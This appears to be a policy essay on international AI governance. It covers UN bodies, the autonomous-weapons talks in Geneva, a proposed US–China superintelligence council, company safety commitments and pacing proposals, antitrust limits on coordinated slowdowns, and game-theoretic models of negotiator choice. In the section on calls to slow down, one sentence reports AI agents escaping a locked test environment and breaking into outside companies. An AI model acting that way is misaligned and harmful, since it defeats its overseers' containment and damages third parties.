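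The Assembly could only accept or reject Guterres's list as a whole. It approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, and Washington also complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN chose the members, as the Inquirer reported. Guterres replied that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates. The complaint about transparency has some merit, because only about one applicant in 65 got a place, and general criteria can't explain such a narrow choice. But publishing fuller reasons would probably not have won American support, since the United States also objected to the UN working on the subject at all.

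### Guterres's one-year deadline

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a worldwide framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). They could begin with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should use the Dialogue and the panel to build such cooperation (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

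Neither the Dialogue nor the panel can currently negotiate the framework. The Dialogue next meets for only two days, on 3–4 May 2027, and the panel only assesses evidence. The General Assembly would probably have to appoint new co-facilitators, and the last pair's experience suggests that progress would be slow. Governments agreed in September 2024 to create the panel and the Dialogue, but didn't settle how the two would work until August 2025. A framework with independent oversight would be much more contentious. The Assembly could adopt one over American objections, but its resolutions generally don't bind governments, and the United States has the most to submit to oversight.

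Guterres won't be in office to push for the AI risk framework either, since he leaves at the end of 2026, according to The Munich Eye's *Antonio Guterres urges AI risk framework within a year at Barbados summit*. A secretary-general can convene meetings and propose names but has no concessions to trade, so the framework's prospects depend largely on whether a government with more influence takes it up.

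### The autonomous-weapons talks

Two days before the Barbados speech, governments finished a week of talks in Geneva on weapons that select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus.

The Netherlands had chaired the expert group on autonomous weapons since 2024. As chair, it wrote and repeatedly revised a "rolling text" of possible rules, and by September 2026 more than 70 states considered the group's work a good enough basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Julien Thöni of Switzerland was president of the November conference, which had to decide what would happen to that work. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, drafted the mandate for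 the next round and discussed it privately with other Geneva missions (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

*Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that seven countries had already offered a faster version. The American proposal appears in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

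| Proposal | Timetable | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Seven countries, October | 25 days of talks in 2027 | Draft protocol |
| Schialer, 23 October | 30 days over 2027 and 2028 | Draft protocol |
| United States, November | Five more years | Voluntary guidelines |
| Final decision, 21 November | Report in 2028 | "An instrument", legal status undecided |

The parties kept Schialer's deadline but not the protocol. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, kept out observers including the European Union, and refused to accept the word "negotiate". The parties settled on "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Three weeks earlier, 163 countries had voted for negotiations in a General Assembly committee, with five against, but the CCW's rules allowed a single government to block them. Stanciuc cites a Brazilian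 diplomat who told Politico that Austria, Brazil and other supporters of a treaty gave way in the final hours because they were afraid of leaving with nothing.

The decision leaves open whether the rules will be binding, what they will prohibit and how much human control they will require. It also lets each government choose its own "governmental experts", and a government that opposes new rules has little reason to send people who would make them easier to write. Larger military powers usually send officers and defense-ministry lawyers along with their diplomats, while smaller states often rely on someone from their Geneva mission. A delegation needs a lawyer to judge whether a proposed rule fits existing law on armed conflict, and an engineer or officer to judge whether an operator could really supervise a swarm of drones.

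Treaty supporters could take the subject to the General Assembly, where they have a majority. But the countries with the most advanced weapons could then ignore the result, which is largely why people have tolerated the CCW's rules for so long.

### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that would ban the largest AI training runs and some AI research. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. As many countries as possible would join, but an Executive Council would govern the agreement. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could add others, such as states with "specific leverage over AI development".

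Part of their case is speed. The draft bans training that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and requires approval above 10<sup>22</sup>. Because algorithms keep improving, the limit might have to come down quickly, and each extra party that must consent could delay the change. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each party independently has a 98 percent chance of accepting a given change. Two parties would both accept it 96 percent of the time, but 128 parties, as in the CCW, would all accept it less than 8 percent of the time. If those countries formed six blocs, each with the same 98 percent chance, the figure would rise to 89 percent. Real governments don't decide independently, but the Geneva talks were a fair example of the problem.

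Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped advanced AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two countries would therefore need other states to join. Scher and colleagues expect them to persuade nearly all of these states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or by imposing sanctions if that fails. If necessary, the coalition would disrupt other countries' superintelligence projects.

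Many governments would resent this arrangement. They would have to accept inspectors and limits on research without a vote on either, and could face sanctions for refusing. Guterres told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", according to UN News' *Guterres* (2026). At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants asked for shared regional pools of AI chips. The United States itself cited sovereignty when it objected to the UN panel, and other governments could easily make the same argument against a council run from Washington and Beijing.

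Some of the excluded states have leverage. Companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan make chips or equipment that frontier AI depends on, and the plan relies on tracking those chips. Their governments could ask for seats in return for helping, and the council would be wise to agree. Countries without leverage would depend on the two powers' goodwill.

The argument from speed is strongest for technical changes after the agreement is in force, such as lowering a limit, and weaker for the original terms, which countries have to be willing to accept. All the members could negotiate the initial agreement and let a small council adjust its numerical limits within set bounds. Smaller gatherings like the Paris Call avoid the problem because joining is voluntary, but a halt that leaves out one capable developer could fail. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will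 for their agreement doesn't yet exist.

### How unofficial dialogues choose people

Organizers of unofficial talks can pick participants much more freely. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are invitation-only. Bengio and other prominent scientists, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, have convened them, and most participants are senior researchers from China and the West.

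The fullest advice on selecting participants is in *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which recommends mainly technical people who hold no official role and will engage constructively. Including some participants from third countries can make the meeting feel less like a contest between the United States and China. Inviting the same people each time builds trust, while inviting new ones spreads the contacts more widely, and the paper leaves that balance to the organizers. It also suggests keeping confidential who said what, and perhaps who attended. Heide later co-founded the organization that runs the International Dialogues.

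Choosing constructive people makes sense if the aim is to learn together. But their agreement is weak evidence of what their governments would accept, because the organizers left out many people who would have objected.

A dialogue can still help governments. Its participants can work out technical details before officials need them, and each side can learn from a published statement that the other's experts are worried too. Guest and colleagues think this could help when both countries hold back on safety measures because neither expects the other to follow. Participants can also bring ideas from a dialogue to governments, and Bengio now presents evidence to them as co-chair of the UN panel. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties on average than their counterparts, as Soviet scientists did at the Pugwash meetings during the Cold War. The Chinese participants'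 remarks may therefore reveal more about official thinking, although they may be less free to speak.

The most awkward risk is that experts will teach one another how to build more powerful systems. The people best able to discuss the dangers of frontier models also know the most about making them, so organizers have to steer them away from technical details that might have been useful. Participants can also damage their careers by meeting people seen at home as adversaries, and officials may suspect them of conducting foreign policy without permission.

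The role of AI companies in these meetings is especially hard to settle. Companies have much of the knowledge that the talks need, but the experts surveyed for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Geneva Graduate Institute, rated them lowest of any group on qualities such as trustworthiness. The students recommend inviting people from the teams that build the models instead of the companies' policy staff. Engineers could probably answer more of the questions, but their employer would still decide what they were allowed to say.

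## Who speaks for AI companies

Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, so governments can hardly negotiate over AI without those companies. A company can take part by advising a government's delegation, lobbying, signing a commitment in its own name or negotiating with its rivals. Its representatives can promise quite different things in each case.

| Position | Who usually acts for the company | Who decides |
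|---|---|---|
| Adviser to a delegation | Safety researchers, engineers, policy staff | The government, though the company controls what it discloses |
| Lobbyist | Policy staff; the chief executive on large questions | Legislators and officials |
| Signatory | The chief executive or another senior officer | The chief executive, subject to the board |
| Party to talks with rivals | Executives, safety teams and lawyers | The chief executive and board, within competition law |

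A chief executive can normally sign for the company, but the board can replace the chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so nobody there can easily overrule him. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned five days later, after most employees threatened to leave. Anyone relying on a company's promise should therefore ask what its directors and staff think of it, much as a foreign negotiator would ask about a legislature.

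### Advising a government

Companies are most useful to negotiators as technical advisers, and they already give governments technical help outside the talks. For example, Anthropic and the US nuclear security agency developed software to detect dangerous nuclear requests to a model. According to Asia Society, other developers are getting the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

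Kimmel, a former US diplomat who has studied AI talks at the research group GovAI, thinks governments should use companies' expertise but make the decisions themselves. Washington could begin by asking for public comments, as it did for the Board of Trade. Companies could then say which safety practices they support and which would work less well without China's participation. Unlike private advice, public comments also let Congress and rival companies see what each company asked for.

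Kimmel also asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China to rate twelve possible topics for an AI dialogue. They rated only two as more than 50 percent feasible: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The second would need a lot of help from companies, which own the models. Six people involved in unofficial AI talks were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample of thirteen, mostly Kimmel's own contacts, is too small to be conclusive, but the difference between the two groups is a reason to include some experienced diplomats alongside the technical advisers.

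Company advisers have a conflict of interest because they have products to sell. Nvidia wants to sell more chips in China, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the US government to keep its export controls. A delegation that consulted only one of them could get a slanted view of what the controls achieve, even if everything it heard was true. Governments had a similar problem with chemical companies when they negotiated the ban on chemical weapons. It helps to consult rival companies and to have officials who can check their answers.

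Outsiders can't tell whether company staff advise either side in the US–China AI dialogue. Executives do have access to the US president. Several were at the White House on 29 September, four days after Xi's state visit ended, to sign a safety accord. An executive who talks to a president around the time of a summit may influence him more than any technical adviser could, but has no authority to offer China anything.

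### What the companies have signed

They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists the signatories as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Amodei and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Altman was giving a speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day, which probably explains why Brockman signed instead.

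The signatories endorsed internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Some of the companies already had several of these in place. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The board committee could be the most useful part, because a government that doubted a chief executive's account of a model would have someone else at the company to ask.

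The Paris Call followed six weeks later. Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the talks by video, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Bessent also took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The first list of signatories had six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's copy, published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one company, Sakana AI. The declaration was still open to new signatures, which explains the additions but not the omission.

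In the text on Government.nl, the developers were willing to promise more on some points than on others. They "commit" to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but only "acknowledge" the risk that people will strip the safeguards from a model. They "recognize the importance" of internal governance that includes reporting lines to protect their researchers. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call is too weak, which is fair, since it contains no shared limits on risk. The signatories promise strict compliance with standards that national authorities establish or recognize, but this adds little in a country whose authorities have set none.

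Google and Meta have both signed other such agreements, including the White House accord and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They may have declined to sign the Paris text because they disliked its references to oversight by national authorities, or because they saw no reason to sign something their own government had not.

The Seoul commitments were in some ways stricter than the Paris Call. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, that stated what level of risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. However, each company chose its own level and judged for itself whether a model had reached it.

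The companies kept their promise to publish safety frameworks better than one might have expected. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Some signatories missed the deadline, and nobody had the power to penalize them. A 2025 California law, SB 53, later required the largest developers to publish a framework. The best argument for voluntary commitments may be that once most of an industry has promised to do something, legislators can require it with little opposition. It is harder to tell whether the promise to withhold a dangerous model works, because a company that stopped a project early might never tell anyone.

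### The calls to slow down

In 2026, people at the leading companies began asking governments to help slow AI development. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies.

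A week later, employees of several developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

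The letter's signatories, including senior executives, could speak only for themselves. Amodei signed, and readers could easily mistake a chief executive's signature for the company's. OpenAI published a separate statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company agreed that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to work that the US government would lead. OpenAI thus supported the letter's aim but did not say what it would do or when.

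Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. There were three steps:

- Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's.
- Democratic governments would work with industry to control the pace of development.
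- The United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favorably. Trent (2026) says in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, did too.

The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, "speed limits" on AI that builds its own successors, and the overall pace of development. The legislation would let the government block risky training. It might also require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". This is compatible with Anthropic's statement in June, since a company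 can want the world to be able to pause without wanting it to pause now. But a foreign official who read only one of the two documents could easily misjudge what Anthropic wants.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The charge has some merit. Anthropic is ahead, as Karpf points out, and a slower race could help it stay there. Large companies can also afford audits more easily than small ones. But a waiting period between generations of models would restrict the leader at least as much as anyone else, and Anthropic would lose revenue by waiting. Whether the law favored incumbents would depend mostly on details such as which developers it exempted. A proposal could also be good for both Anthropic and everyone else.

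### What a chief executive's statement commits a company to

A chief executive's essay does very little to bind the company legally. An executive who endorses a slowdown can approve a larger training run two days later, because courts seldom treat a general statement of what an industry ought to do as a promise. A company can get into legal trouble for deceiving customers or investors about what it already does, and Anthropic will have more investors to consider once it sells shares to the public.

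Even a written commitment can leave a company a lot of discretion. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. OpenAI would presumably decide which projects counted and whether one was close.

The incentives are also awkward. In this example with invented numbers, two companies each choose whether to slow down. Each cell shows what the first company gets.

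| First company's payoff (illustrative) | Rival slows | Rival does not slow |
|---|---|---|
| First company slows | 8 | 2 |
| First company does not slow | 10 | 4 |

The first company gains 2 by not slowing, whatever its rival does. The rival has the same choice, so neither slows and each gets 4, although each would get 8 if both slowed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both chief executives could sincerely say that everyone should slow down, because 8 is better than 4, and then carry on as before. Their statements are still useful to a government, since they suggest that the companies would accept a rule binding both. A penalty of 3 for not slowing would change each company's choice.

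For the same reason, an executive's request for a law means more than a call for everyone to be careful, because the company would have to obey the law. But the request commits the company to little if the executive expects Congress to do nothing. The most convincing evidence is a burden that a company takes on alone. Anthropic committed to the first of Amodei's September steps without waiting for its rivals, and by November it was working with outside evaluators, including METR, which used internal data to assess how fast the company was moving.

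### What rival laboratories may agree on

Two companies in a prisoner's dilemma would normally want to make a deal, but American competition law may forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as deals between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A pact to delay new models resembles a limit on output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause Anthropic had raised.

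A safety purpose may not make the pact legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to weigh that argument because Congress had chosen to favor competition, and only Congress could change that policy. AI companies could argue that their case differs because the product itself may be dangerous and the delay would be temporary. No court has settled the question for frontier AI, and few general counsels would want their company to be the test case.

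Without such a pact, each rival can still slow down on its own. Rivals can also jointly lobby for a law that slows all of them, because the courts protect joint requests to government. They can usually share information about attacks and develop tests together, as long as they leave out prices and release plans. Lawyers therefore help set the agenda for meetings, and a safety researcher who attends may have to avoid discussing when the next model is coming out.

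The Frontier Model Forum works mostly within these limits. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members compare safety practices and fund research, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum can't order a member to delay a model. Under the White House accord, the six companies' representatives are also to meet regularly to establish "standards and best practices".

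Even public statements carry some legal risk. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that a September lawsuit accused the four companies, including Musk's SpaceXAI, of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. The four executives who wrote or endorsed the September essay come from these companies. The plaintiffs will need evidence of an actual agreement, and four people approving of the same essay probably isn't enough. But in 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, which published newspaper coupons, of using a public call with investors to invite its main rival to end a price war, and Valassis settled.

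Companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" suggests it thinks the companies want protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) also reject the exemption in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling it a ruse.

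An article in Lawfare proposes something narrower, safe harbors that would legally protect defined kinds of safety cooperation. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law is enough or companies need clearer guidance from the agencies.

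Guidance would be quicker than a new law but would protect companies less. The Justice Department can already tell companies that it doesn't intend to challenge a particular plan, but customers can still sue and, if they win, collect three times their losses. An act of Congress could remove that risk in the United States, though not in Europe. It would be safer to protect specific activities, with officials present and minutes kept, than to exempt anything that companies describe as safety. If the goal is a slowdown, a law requiring one would be better still, because companies would not need to agree among themselves and those that stayed out of the talks would also have to comply.

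### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators learn much of what they know about a company from its staff, so it matters which employees may talk to them and about what. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

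OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers it fired broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

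Both accounts could be partly true. A company can ask a researcher to work with an evaluator but forbid sharing certain documents, and the researcher can reasonably believe that the assignment includes sharing them. Judging between the accounts would require knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. Basu notes that ten days earlier, The New York Times had reported that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings. That timing made suspicion likely, but it doesn't show why the company fired the three researchers.

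A month after the dismissals, OpenAI signed the Paris Call, which has a line about protecting internal researchers. In it, governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Neither passage clearly covers an employee who talks to a private evaluator as part of the job. A company that invites evaluators in could fix this by writing down who may brief them, what those people may disclose and who settles disputes. Without such rules, unsure employees will probably say less, and the evaluator may not find out what it has missed.

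## Choosing a negotiator whose preferences differ from the government's

Governments and companies seem to have chosen most of their AI negotiators for their rank, job or knowledge. A principal (the government or company being represented) might also choose someone because that person's preferences differ from its own. A *hard negotiator* values an agreement less than the principal does, and so demands more in exchange for it. Deliberately sending one is the best-known form of strategic delegation. It can work well if only one side does it, but when both sides do, both often end up worse off.

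### Schelling's argument

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the original argument in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), and it reached a wider audience in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to get it for $16,000. Refusing to go higher isn't very convincing, because the seller knows the buyer would rather pay more than lose the house. It is easier to persuade people of things that are true, so the buyer needs to become unable to pay more. If the buyer is a company, its board can authorize an agent to pay at most $16,000 and then not meet again for several months. A seller who knows this has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

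The board's agent is useful because nobody can change the instructions in time, but an agent can also help by having different interests. Schelling's example is a car insurer, which can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can because it has a reputation to protect in later claims. The economics of strategic delegation grew mostly out of this possibility. In both cases, the other side has to see the commitment, or the principal has given up flexibility without gaining anything. Both sides may also commit themselves to incompatible terms.

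Later economists turned the argument into a three-step model. The principal picks a delegate. The delegates bargain according to their own preferences, usually reaching the Nash solution. The principal must then accept the result, and judges it by the principal's own preferences.

### What one side can gain

In this example with invented numbers, an agreement on testing AI models is worth 10 to A. Its value to B, *x*, becomes known only during the talks and is equally likely to be anything from −4 to 16. Each side gets 0 if the talks fail. Even when *x* is −4, the two sides' combined gain from agreement is 6, so they ought to make a deal every time.

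A's delegate values the deal at *h*. If A pays B *t*, A's delegate sees a gain of *h* − *t* and B sees a gain of *x* + *t*. The Nash solution makes these gains equal, so A pays (*h* − *x*)/2. (If this is negative, B pays A.) Each delegate then sees a gain of (*h* + *x*)/2, and they reach a deal only if *h* + *x* is at least 0.

A faithful delegate has an *h* of 10. With this delegate, A pays (10 − *x*)/2 and keeps 5 + *x*/2. Since *x* averages 6, A averages 8, and so does B. The results below are for other delegates A could send.

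| A's delegate values the deal at (illustrative) | Talks fail | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (faithful) | never | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 7 | never | 9.50 | 6.50 |
| 4 | never | 11.00 | 5.00 |
| 4/3 | 13.3% | 11.27 | 3.76 |
| 0 | 20% | 11.20 | 3.20 |
| −8 | 60% | 8.00 | 0.80 |

Going from 10 to 4 costs A nothing. The delegate pays 3 less in every deal and never walks away, because *x* is never below −4. Below 4, the delegate starts to refuse deals that A would have liked. Averaging A's gain over the values of *x* that still produce a deal, and counting 0 for the rest, gives

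A's average = (224 + 2*h* − 0.75*h*²) ÷ 20,

which is highest when *h* is 4/3. At that point, making the delegate slightly harder no longer helps. Lowering *h* by one small unit saves A half a unit in the 86.7 percent of cases that still end in a deal, which is worth 0.433. It also loses another 5 percent of the deals, each worth about 8.67 to A, and that costs 0.433 too.

In the last row of the table, which is probably the most surprising, a delegate who thinks the deal would leave A worse off by 8 does as well for A as a faithful one, even though the talks fail 60 percent of the time. The deals that are reached favor A enough to make up for the failures. The two sides together lose whatever the failed deals would have been worth, and B bears nearly all of that loss.

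A can get these results only by staying out of the talks. If *x* turns out to be −2, for example, the delegate with an *h* of 4/3 refuses a deal, even though the two sides could have shared gains of 8. A will be tempted to overrule the delegate, and if B expects that, B will wait for A to do so. In the model, B accepts whatever it can get, but a real government might resent A's choice of negotiator enough to walk out, or might send a hard negotiator of its own.

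### When both sides do it

B doesn't know *x* when it picks a delegate, but it can pick someone who values the deal less than B does by a fixed amount. If each side makes its best choice given what the other does, both delegates undervalue the deal by 6.5, so they agree only when the true gains, 10 + *x*, are at least 13. The talks fail 35 percent of the time, and each side averages about 6.34 instead of 8.

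| Average for A, then B (illustrative) | B's delegate is faithful | B's delegate undervalues by 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A's delegate is faithful | 8.00, 8.00 | 4.75, 11.09 |
| A's delegate undervalues by 6.5 | 11.09, 4.75 | 6.34, 6.34 |

This is the same prisoner's dilemma that AI companies face over slowing down, with sending a hard delegate in place of racing. The two sides could promise each other to send faithful negotiators, but the promise would be difficult to check, because inspectors can't measure how much a finance minister wants an agreement the way they can count chips.

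*Have your lawyer call my lawyer* (Jones 1989) presents an early model in which two sides each choose a delegate to negotiate the division of two goods. In the main case, both choose someone whose preferences differ from their own, unless the two sides have identical tastes. The two sides can never both gain from using delegates in this model. One may gain at the other's expense, but often both lose.

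These results depend on how principals pay their delegates. Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, describes earlier work by Fershtman, Judd and Kalai in which principals tie the delegate's pay to the outcome by contract. With enough freedom over the contract, principals can bring about any efficient deal they could have reached themselves. This helps companies, which can pay bonuses, but governments mostly pay officials a salary, so they have to rely on choosing someone with suitable preferences.

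### Who decides what happens if talks fail

Segendorff's model has two nations, each of which divides its resources between something that benefits only itself, such as health care, and something that benefits both, such as cutting carbon emissions. Each nation's principal sends a citizen to bargain over how much to spend on the shared good. The outcome depends on who sets national policy if the talks fail. Under "weak delegation" the principals take back the decision, while under "strong delegation" each delegate decides for their own country.

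The table gives Segendorff's numbers for two identical nations. The payoffs are in arbitrary units, so only comparisons between them mean anything.

| Arrangement | Share each nation spends on the shared good | Each principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No talks | 0.80 | 1.278 |
| Principals bargain in person | 0.90 | 1.340 |
| Weak delegation | 0.86 | 1.327 |
| Strong delegation | 0.75 | 1.223 |

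Weak delegation loses about a fifth of what the principals could have gained by bargaining in person, but it is still better than no talks. Strong delegation is worse than no talks. Under strong delegation, a delegate who cares little about the shared good would spend very little on it if talks broke down. This would make a breakdown worse for the other side, so the delegate gets better terms. Both principals therefore choose delegates who care much less than they do. The delegates reach an agreement, but it calls for less spending than each principal would have chosen alone.

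In a second essay, Segendorff lets the principals choose how much power to hand over to their negotiators. They hand over all of it, because each is better off doing so whatever the other does.

The US–China talks look more like weak delegation. If they collapse, Trump, Xi, their agencies and the companies, rather than Bessent and He Lifeng, will decide how fast the two countries build frontier models. A company is closer to the dangerous case, because the chief executive who negotiates for it also runs it when there is no agreement. A board that chose an aggressive chief executive would get better terms from rivals, but the race would be faster if they couldn't agree.

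Voters can also be the principal. In *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting* (Buchholz, Haupt and Peters, 2005), citizens elect the governments that will negotiate an environmental agreement, and they have a reason to back candidates who are less green than they are. When pollution harms every country equally wherever it comes from, the winners don't care about the environment at all and their agreement achieves nothing. If voters knew that governments couldn't negotiate, they might elect greener governments, and the environment could be cleaner than it would be with negotiations.

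This result is clever, but it requires voters to think ahead from the election to the talks and the terms, and to care enough about the subject to vote on it. It also depends on the set-up. *Does Strategic Voting Undermine the Success of an International Environmental Agreement?* considers two unlike countries that can't pay each other. One elects a greener government than its median voter would like and the other a less green one, and their agreement cuts pollution by more than they would without cooperating. Dangerous AI resembles global pollution in that an accident in one country could harm every other, but international AI talks have decided few elections so far.

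### When the other side cannot see the negotiator's preferences

A hard negotiator gets better terms because the other side expects a refusal and lowers its demands. In the illustrative deal, if A secretly sends the delegate with an *h* of 4/3, B assumes the delegate is faithful and demands the payment it would ask of a faithful one. The delegate refuses unless *x* is at least 7.33. About 57 percent of the talks fail, and A averages 4.69, compared with the 8 it would have got by sending a faithful delegate.

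A secret preference for toughness therefore hurts A, at least while B's demands stay the same. To benefit, A has to send someone known to be tough, or publish the negotiator's instructions and make them hard to change. A government that keeps its mandate secret to stay flexible gives up most of this advantage.

Uncertainty about a negotiator's views can still help, if the other side knows that it's uncertain. *Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision* (Lamprecht and Thum, 2022) builds on Konrad and Thum's idea of appointing someone who is no tougher on average but whose views are hard to read. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a deal is worth 10 to B and would cost A 4, and that B makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If A's delegate also puts the cost at 4, B offers 4 and A gains nothing. Suppose instead that A's delegate is equally likely to put the cost at 2.5 or 5.5.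 An offer of 2.5 would succeed half the time and let B keep 7.5, for an average of 3.75. An offer of 5.5 would always succeed and let B keep 4.5, so B offers 5.5 and A gains 1.5.

This has a limit, because if the delegate might put the cost at either 1 or 7, B does better to offer 1 and risk a refusal. The delegate accepts half the time, and A then loses 3 because it receives 1 for a deal that really costs it 4. In Lamprecht and Thum's full model, the parties also decide how much of the public good to provide. They always reach an agreement, but it provides less than would be best for the two of them together.

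Lamprecht and Thum suggest that a newcomer may be useful because nobody can predict how someone without a track record will act. Schelling's argument instead favors a negotiator with a long and consistent track record. On either account, a government should avoid sending someone whom everybody knows to be desperate for a deal.

### When payments make things worse

The illustrative deal assumed that A and B could pay each other. In *Do Side Payments Help?* (Harstad 2008), such payments can rescue a project that one party would otherwise veto. But they also give each party a reason to send a more reluctant delegate, who can demand compensation, and reluctant delegates approve too few projects.

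If A and B couldn't make payments, they would reach a deal whenever *x* was at least 0. Neither would gain from sending a hard delegate, since they would have nothing to haggle over, so both would send faithful ones.

| Arrangement (illustrative) | Talks fail | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments, faithful delegates | 20% | 8.00 | 6.40 |
| Payments, faithful delegates | never | 8.00 | 8.00 |
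| Payments, hard delegates on both sides | 35% | 6.34 | 6.34 |

Payments benefit the two sides together if each sends a delegate who shares its preferences, but they hurt both if each picks the delegate who best serves its interests. Harstad finds that payments do harm when the parties are similar and the project's value is typically high but uncertain. Adding parties makes a stalemate more likely when there are no payments, but it also leads parties to choose their delegates more strategically.

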